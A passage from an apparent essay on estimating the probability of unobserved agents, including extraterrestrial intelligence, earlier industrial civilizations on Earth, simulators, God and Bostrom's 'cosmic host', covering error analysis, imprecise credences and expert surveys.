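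Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The model for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test failed because it left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Baak and Snoek's rerun also appears to contain a calculation error.

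Such errors are common enough to take into account. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The literature on ETI has errors too, including those already described in papers by Sandberg and colleagues and by Kipping.

Selection effects can cause model errors too. Physicists had argued that a particle collider at Brookhaven was safe, partly on the grounds that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk stayed very low.

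Extra uncertainty can lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but it can't move a probability near zero or 100 percent much except toward the middle. A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are. Two Drake equations with the same list of factors are not independent.

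### One number or a range

The analyst still has to state a result, but philosophers disagree about whether so little evidence can ever justify a single number.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to believe that there is one correct probability that the next object will be toothpaste. James Joyce, Isaac Levi and others conclude that a rational person should have no precise credence in such cases, because precision would misrepresent the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the usual way to represent this state, in which a person holds a set of probabilities, reports the lowest and highest, and updates each one when evidence arrives.

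Elga objects that nobody can act sensibly on such a range. Suppose someone's credence that the galaxy has another civilization is 10 to 80 percent, and a bookmaker offers two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if there is another civilization and wins $15 if there isn't. The second wins $15 if there is another civilization and loses $10 if there isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

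The first bet is attractive to anyone whose probability is below 60 percent, and the second to anyone whose probability is above 40 percent, so anyone with a single probability would take at least one. The range of 10 to 80 percent extends past both thresholds. Under the most natural rules, someone with this range may therefore refuse each bet in turn and give up $5 for nothing. Requiring people to use the midpoint, 45 percent, would prevent this, but it would bring back the precision the range was meant to avoid.

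Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A person who knows that both bets are coming could plan to take both, whatever the probability is. Elga's defenders can answer that the person must still follow the plan when the second bet is offered, after the decision on the first has been made.

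Imprecise credences have a second problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose someone's range for the existence of certain agents runs from 1 to 99 percent, and a search with a 90 percent chance of finding them finds nothing. Updating each end gives a range from 0.1 to 91 percent. A range from zero to 100 percent would never narrow. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises this problem against the view that a person's set of credences should include everything compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it. A range for ETI is therefore useful only if its author has excluded some priors and can say why.

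Elga's argument is about how one person should choose, so it doesn't settle what an author should publish. He also allows that two people with the same evidence may hold different precise credences. A single number therefore suits someone who needs one to make a decision, such as whether to fund a search. Readers who may not share the author's priors need the answers under several assumptions. For the model tested above, a useful statement would be that the chance of N being below one is 10 percent if life begins on every habitable planet, 52 percent if its rate is centred on one origin per planet and extremely uncertain, and 98 percent if the rate is log-uniform between 10⁻²⁰⁰ and 1. All three figures treat our existence as uninformative and don't account for any search results.

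### Do invented numbers mislead?

Many scientists dislike this kind of estimate. They say that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks more precise than it is, and that newspapers then report it as a discovery. People repeat a figure like "about 73 percent" more often than the range of 13 to 94 percent that came with it.

One reply is that a decision still depends on an estimate even if nobody states a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk, argues that we have to use rough and disputed probabilities "whenever a choice cannot be avoided", because doing nothing is also a choice. If Senator Proxmire had written down the estimate behind his decision to cut off NASA's search, others could have seen which factor he thought was close to zero.

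This defence covers only people who must make a decision, and most people who quote a figure for N have none to make. It also justifies only rough numbers. Calling the calculation a way of organizing ignorance doesn't help if the author publishes only the final figure. The objection is fair in that case, but much weaker if the author also states the assumptions and shows how changing them affects the result.

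### What a survey of scientists can add

One could also survey experts instead of building a model. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed astrobiologists in 2024 to ask whether they agreed that various kinds of extraterrestrial life are likely to exist somewhere in the universe. Of the 1,176 who received the question about basic life, 521 answered. Agreement was 86.6 percent for basic life, 67.4 percent for complex life and 58.2 percent for intelligence like ours or greater. On intelligence, 10.2 percent disagreed and nearly a third were neutral.

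The team also tested two common suspicions: that astrobiologists are optimists who chose the field for that reason, and that physicists are more hopeful than biologists. Of 534 scientists from other fields, 88.4 percent also agreed that basic extraterrestrial life likely exists, though this group was more likely than astrobiologists to disagree strongly (2.4 percent against 0.4). Physicists' and biologists' answers did not differ significantly.

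These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. The 58.2 percent includes everyone who thinks intelligent life likely, whether they are 60 percent sure or 99 percent sure. The question also covers the whole universe, which may be infinite, so someone could agree that such life is likely and still think there is none elsewhere in the Milky Way.

Vickers and colleagues combine agreement with the strength of the evidence, using a grid from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and conclude that moderate confidence in basic extraterrestrial life is justified. An anonymous reviewer objected that the evidence is effectively zero. Vickers and colleagues replied that indirect evidence counts, and reported that a panel of four at an astrobiology centre in Edinburgh had scored it seven out of ten after about 20 minutes' discussion. The exercise was informal, and the panel members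 belonged to the community whose opinion was in question.

Expert judgment is trustworthy mainly when experts get feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so they can check whether it rains on 70 percent of the days they give a 70 percent chance. No astrobiologist has ever found out whether a planet around another star is inhabited. If the same argument from the size of the universe persuaded most of the 521 respondents, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to 521. The survey is still a good guide to which priors informed people find reasonable, and anyone whose model gave basic life a negligible chance would need to explain why so many of them are wrong.

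Claims about particular discoveries can eventually be checked. In 2025 Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about two announcements, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*. Only 6.6 percent agreed that scientists had probably found life on the exoplanet K2-18b, and 15.1 percent agreed that scientists had probably found ancient life in a rock on Mars.

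The team then converted the answers into credences, from 5 percent for "strongly disagree" to 95 percent for "strongly agree", with 50 percent for "neutral". The averages were 28.4 percent for K2-18b and 40.8 percent for Mars. These look high for claims that so few people accepted, mainly because each neutral answer counted as 50 percent. Some neutral respondents may have declined to speculate, and leaving all of them out lowers the averages to about 20 and 35 percent. The average for Mars is higher in both calculations, so the comparison is more reliable than either average.

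The team plans to repeat both surveys in 2028. If new measurements or a returned Martian sample settle either claim, the surveys will start to show how well astrobiologists' confidence matches the truth.

### Judging someone else's estimate

A reader who meets a probability that unobserved agents exist can test it with these questions.

1. Which agents does the estimate cover, in what region and period? "Alone in the galaxy now" and "alone in the universe ever" can differ by many orders of magnitude.
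2. Does the probability of each step assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and does the total include other routes to the same outcome?
3. What is the lowest value that the prior allows for the least-known factor, and what evidence supports that limit?
4. Did the author carry the whole range through the calculation, or multiply single numbers?
5. What was the probability before the evidence? If the evidence only removed one possibility, the rest of the answer is the prior.
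6. How likely was the search to succeed if the agents existed?
7. Which anthropic rule did the author use, and what would the others give?
8. What is the smallest change that would reverse the conclusion, and can anyone rule that change out?
9. If the probability is close to zero or 100 percent, does it allow for a mistake in the model?
10. Has anyone else reproduced the figures from the stated inputs, with the same units?

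## Applying the method to simulators, vanished civilizations and gods

The same questions apply to other unobserved agents, although fewer of the questions have good answers. Civilizations that may have existed on Earth before humans are the easiest case after ETI, because geologists can look for their traces.

### Earlier industry on Earth

Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, ask whether anyone could detect an industrial civilization that ended millions of years ago. By industrial they mean able to harness energy on a global scale. They consider only land-dwellers who lived between about 400 million and four million years ago.

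The estimate has three factors: how many vanished industrial civilizations to expect, the chance that one left a trace that still exists, and the chance that geologists would recognize it. We have no base rate for the first factor, because humans are the only known case and we would observe our own case whether industrial civilizations were common or rare. The absence of living predecessors is only weak evidence against earlier civilizations, since we probably would not have arisen if another species had kept control of the planet.

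Most of what is known concerns the other two factors.

| Trace | How long it could last | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large structures | Tens of thousands of years | Erosion |
| Objects and fossils | Little chance of finding any older than four million years | Cities cover under 1% of Earth's surface, and few animals leave fossils |
| Drop in carbon-13 from burning fossil fuels | Hundreds of millions of years | Natural releases of carbon look the same |
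| Plastics and synthetic chemicals | Unknown, perhaps very long | Another species might not make them |
| Plutonium-244 | 3% remains after 400 million years | Needs something like a nuclear war |

Palaeontologists have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons, or a handful for every 100,000 years that dinosaurs existed. A species that lasted only as long as ours has so far could easily be missing from the fossil record. Ocean sediment builds up at a few centimetres per thousand years, so 300 years of industry would leave a layer about a centimetre thick. The ocean floor also holds no sediment older than about 170 million years.

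Geologists do find abrupt changes that resemble our effect on the planet. About 56 million years ago, a large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps within 5,000 years. Temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C, and the proportion of carbon-13 fell by more than three parts per thousand. Humans have so far caused about 1°C of warming and a carbon-13 fall of about one part per thousand. Magma pushing into rock rich in organic matter is a plausible natural cause of the ancient event. Human changes look faster, but burrowing animals and gaps in the sediment can hide whether an ancient change took only a few centuries.

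Any species that burned fossil fuels would leave the carbon signal, but so would volcanoes. Plastic would be much harder to attribute to natural causes, but nobody knows whether other industrial species would make it. A longer-lasting civilization might also leave less evidence, because it would probably have to find cleaner ways to live.

A natural reactor in Gabon shows that a single trace can mislead. In 1972 scientists found that uranium ore from Oklo contained less uranium-235 than normal, like spent reactor fuel. Investigators concluded that nuclear fission had started there naturally about two billion years ago. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites the physicist Paul Davies's point that a much younger reactor could not have been natural, so its age would have been evidence of technology.

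Researchers disagree about s, the chance that geologists would have noticed an earlier civilization by now. Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, thinks they probably would have if it had lived within the past few hundred million years and had an impact similar to ours. Schmidt and Frank are less confident. Suppose the prior probability of such a civilization is 1 percent. Finding nothing lowers it to 0.2 percent if s is 80 percent and to about 0.95 percent if s is 5 percent, and both results are small only because the prior was small.

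Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that an earlier civilization existed, and they warn against inventing one to explain every odd layer of rock. They recommend studying how long plastics and other synthetic molecules survive in ocean sediment. This would improve the estimate of s even if it revealed no civilization. Finding one would also matter for ETI, because it would be an actual repeat occurrence, which the Drake equation's fractions leave out.

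Wright extends the search to the rest of the Solar System. Venus and Mars may once have been habitable, and a species from Earth could have travelled beyond it. Artefacts might survive beneath the surface of Mars, the Moon or an asteroid, or in the cold region beyond Neptune, but searches have covered very little of these places. Finding an ancient machine there would not show that it came from another star. The nearest star system is at least 100,000 times farther away than the other planets, and Earth is the only place known to have produced complex life.

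### Are we living in a simulation?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to the point where they could simulate people like their ancestors, almost none of those that do so want to run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in one. His formula for the simulated fraction of people is

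f_sim = f_p f_i N / (f_p f_i N + 1).

Here f_p is the fraction of civilizations that reach the necessary stage, f_i is the fraction of those interested in running simulations, and N is the average number of simulated histories that each interested civilization runs. The formula assumes that a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one. If f_p and f_i are both 1 percent and N is a million, there are 100 simulated people for every real one, and f_sim is 99 percent. If f_p and f_i are both one in a million and N is still a million, f_sim is about one in a million.

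Nobody has measured any of these factors. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) lists a further premise, that conscious minds can be simulated. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no algorithm could reproduce our universe, which would make the simulation hypothesis impossible. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, replies to arguments of this kind that if we live in a simulation, the physics we know may not apply outside it, and that simulators would need to reproduce only what we observe, not the whole universe.

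To get from f_sim to a probability about ourselves, Bostrom uses a form of the principle of indifference. If 99 percent of people like us live in simulations, and nothing shows which group we belong to, he argues, we should be 99 percent sure that we do. *Against Self-Location* (2024) replies that this confidence is rationally permitted but not required, and that it is equally reasonable to be confident that we are real.

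Even with this step, the simulated fraction has to be high before the conclusion follows, and Bostrom never claimed to know that it is. Kipping therefore puts a prior on whether simulations are ever run. He combines Bostrom's first two possibilities into one hypothesis, that nobody runs them, and gives it the same prior as the hypothesis that somebody does. If somebody does and there are N_sim simulated worlds, the probability that we live in one of them is

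½ × N_sim / (N_sim + 1).

Suppose the real world runs ten simulations, half of those simulated worlds each run ten more, and half of the new worlds each run another ten. That makes 10 + 50 + 250, or 310, simulated worlds. The formula then gives 49.8 percent, and adding more worlds can never raise it to 50 percent.

The ceiling equals the prior probability that somebody runs simulations, so it would have been 33 percent if Kipping had given each of Bostrom's three possibilities a third. He also suggests that even odds may be too high for this hypothesis, because it is more complex than the alternative.

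### Ten percent of what?

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He notes that everything we know about computers comes from our own world. If that world is a simulation, what we know may be weak evidence about the real one. A forecast about future simulations therefore makes most sense if we assume we are real.

In his example, if we are real, there is a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one, and a 90 percent chance that there are none. So "we are real and nobody runs simulations" gets a weight of nine, and "we are real and somebody does" gets a weight of one. In the second case there are 100 simulated people for each real one, so "we are simulated" gets a weight of 100. The probability that we are simulated is therefore 100 out of 110, or about 91 percent.

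With Kipping's method, we would apply the 10 percent before asking whether we are real, which gives 10 percent times 100/101, or 9.9 percent. The next table shows the results of both methods for other inputs.

| Chance that simulations are run | Simulated people per real person | Kipping's method | Thomas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 49.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 100 | 9.9% | 91% |
| 10% | 1 billion | 10% | 99.999999% |
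| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

Kipping's and Thomas's methods both have uncomfortable consequences. Under Kipping's, learning that we were real would lower the chance that anyone ever runs simulations from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, much as an early birth counts as evidence of extinction in the doomsday argument. Under Thomas's, the chance that somebody runs simulations is 92 percent before we assume that we are real. Applying self-indication to Kipping's 10 percent gives a similar 91 percent, so the difference between the methods is largely the old disagreement about anthropic rules, which matters more than any forecast about computers.

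Thomas's method also works only if the simulated people have the same relevant evidence as we do. He considers the objection that we know our universe is vast and mostly lifeless, whereas most simulated universes would only look that way. This counts in favour of our being real only if our evidence is how things really are, rather than how they appear. Thomas leans towards thinking the objection fails, but admits he has no compelling argument.

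The two also disagree about what would follow if humans began running such simulations. Kipping says we would then be almost certain to live in one, because we would have ruled out the hypothesis that nobody runs them. Thomas answers that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own, so running some could be evidence that we are real, and would be proof if simulations could never contain others. If the real world runs 100 simulations and each of those runs 100 more, then 100 of the 101 worlds that run simulations are themselves simulated. Someone who started with Kipping's 50 percent probability of being simulated would rise to 99 percent, but someone already sure of this arrangement would lower their odds of being simulated from 10,100 to 1 to 100 to 1.

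Physicists have proposed tests for whether our universe is simulated. Vidal and colleagues describe one that assumes the simulators divide space into a grid. The highest-energy cosmic rays lose energy as they collide with the faint radiation that fills the universe, and if space is a grid, the energy at which this begins should depend on the direction of travel. Other proposals include looking for changes in the constants of nature or for a message in that radiation.

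A negative result from any of these tests hardly changes the odds, because simulators need not use a coarse grid or leave messages. A positive result would be hard to interpret too, since space might be grainy in a universe that nobody made. To calculate a Bayes factor, we would need to know how simulators build universes, and our only examples are the programs that humans write.

### A prior for God

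The philosopher Richard Swinburne made the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of God in *The Existence of God* (1979). He defines God as a single person without a body, who is perfectly good and has unlimited power, knowledge and freedom. Nobody can count universes with and without such a being, so Swinburne bases the prior on simplicity. Scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, and he argues that unlimited power is simpler than any particular amount because a limit would need explaining. He then argues that an orderly universe, conscious beings and religious experiences are all more likely if God exists, and concludes that God more likely than not exists.

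Critics question whether this God is simple. J. L. Mackie objected that every mind we know of acts through a body, so a mind whose intentions take effect directly is a strange starting assumption. Others argue that a perfectly cruel creator with unlimited power seems just as simple. Swinburne replies that an all-knowing being free of irrational desires would see what was good and do it. His reply depends on the disputed view that recognizing something as good is enough to motivate a perfectly free agent.

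Even if everyone agreed on how to rank explanations by simplicity, the ranking alone would not be enough to calculate a probability. Suppose the simplest explanation of the universe is 100 times as probable as each of its rivals. If there are 1,000 rivals, it still has only a 9 percent chance of being right. Judging how reliable simplicity is also raises a reference class problem. Simplicity has a good record in physics, where experiments have tested many theories, but nobody has a record of which explanations for the existence of a universe turned out to be true.

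Swinburne's evidence is also subject to the selection effect, because we could not have observed a universe too disorderly for life. If there are enough universes, some will permit life whether or not God exists, and how much our own universe counts as evidence for God then depends on the anthropic rule.

The main null result for gods is called divine hiddenness. In 1993 the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg argued that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone capable of one. Such a relationship requires believing that God exists, but some people fail to believe through no fault of their own, so Schellenberg concluded that there is no such God. Stephen Maitzen later pointed to geography, noting that at least 95 percent of people in Saudi Arabia believed in God, compared with at most 5 percent in Thailand. This difference is easy to explain by culture, but surprising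 if God wants everyone to believe.

Suppose a loving God would have a 90 percent chance of preventing blameless disbelief, and that such disbelief is certain if there is no God. Observing blameless disbelief then cuts the odds that this God exists by a factor of ten. The 90 percent figure corresponds to a telescope's sensitivity in a radio search, but no one can calibrate it.

Swinburne replies that people need some distance from God to choose freely between good and evil. This would explain some disbelief, but it is hard to see why people in Thailand would need so much more distance than people in Saudi Arabia. Other theists say that God may have reasons we could not expect to understand. If there is a 50 percent chance that such reasons make blameless disbelief certain, the probability of such disbelief given that God exists rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and observing it lowers the odds that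 God exists by less than half.

That reply also weakens Swinburne's positive evidence, because someone who can't predict whether God would prevent disbelief can't easily predict that God would make an orderly universe with people in it. The argument from hiddenness doesn't count against a creator who takes no interest in us, since disbelief is just as likely with such a creator as without one.

### A cosmic host

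Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host could be, for example, simulators, galactic civilizations, superintelligent machines or gods. He thinks humans may have moral and practical reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects the host's norms.

He gives several ways in which this could be true. We may live in a simulation. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilizations. Some theories in physics imply many universes. Some religions say there is a god, and humans may one day build a superintelligence that becomes a host. He adds that the self-indication assumption, if correct, favours a universe with many observers. He concedes that the observable universe may well contain no other civilization.

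Having several routes raises the total probability by an amount that depends on how much they overlap. Four independent routes at 30 percent each would give a 76 percent chance that at least one is real. If all four required the same thing, such as civilizations that survive their own technology, the total could be as low as 30 percent.

If space is infinite and similar throughout, anything with a chance above zero happens somewhere. Other civilizations then almost certainly exist, and the lower limit on q that dominated the estimates for our galaxy no longer matters. But almost all of those civilizations would be too far away ever to reach us, so an infinite universe doesn't make it more likely that any of them affect us.

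Another of Bostrom's arguments would undermine Kipping's calculation. Suppose a quantum event with even odds decides whether a simulator arises. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we are simulated is about 50 percent. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes happen, and simulated people could vastly outnumber real ones, so the chance could be close to 100 percent. Bostrom notes that this holds even if we weight each person by the quantum probability of their branch, because there would be so many simulated people. With that weighting, though, the expected number of simulated people is no higher than if only one outcome happened. The argument applies only where quantum chance decides whether a simulator arises. It fails if minds cannot run on computers, because that would be true in every branch.

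For the host to matter to how we build AI, it must also have preferences about what we do, and we must be able to work out what they are. Bostrom suggests that distant agents might coordinate without any contact by predicting one another's choices, but he accepts that a host could have many members who want different things. *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, and objects that it relies on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and superintelligent machines want and how similarly they think. If the chance that a host exists is 90 percent, but the chances of the two further steps are 10 percent each, the product is 0.9 percent. Raising the first figure to 100 percent would increase the product only to 1 percent.

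The lack of any sign of a host is weak evidence against one. Bostrom points out that simulators might avoid interfering and that a god might hold back to leave people free. In either case, we would be almost as likely to see no sign if a host existed as if none did.

### How the cases compare

| Agents | Measured factors | Search that could have found something | What mostly decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
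| ETI in our galaxy | Stars and planets | Radio surveys; the look of other galaxies | Prior on the origin of life; anthropic rule |
| Earlier industry on Earth | Rates of burial, decay and erosion | Study of rocks and sediments, though few geologists have looked for it | Prior on how often industry arises |
| Simulators | None | Only tests for particular kinds of simulation | Anthropic rule; prior that anyone runs them |
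| A loving God | How many people believe | Observation of blameless disbelief, if we know what God would do | Prior from simplicity; what God would want |
| A cosmic host | None that bears on its preferences | None for the claim as a whole | Size of the universe; how broadly one defines a host |

Astronomers have measured how many places ETI could arise, which informs the prior. Geologists have measured how well Earth preserves evidence, which affects how much an absence of traces should lower the estimate for earlier civilizations. That estimate could therefore improve even if the prior stayed a guess. For example, if a chemist showed that plastic fragments survive for 50 million years, sediments from that period without plastic would be stronger evidence against a species that used it.

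For simulators and gods, the likelihoods are as uncertain as the prior because both depend on what the agents want. An analyst can estimate the likelihoods more precisely by describing the agents in more detail, but each added detail lowers the prior. For example, simulators who use a coarse grid are easier to test for than simulators in general, but they are less likely to exist.
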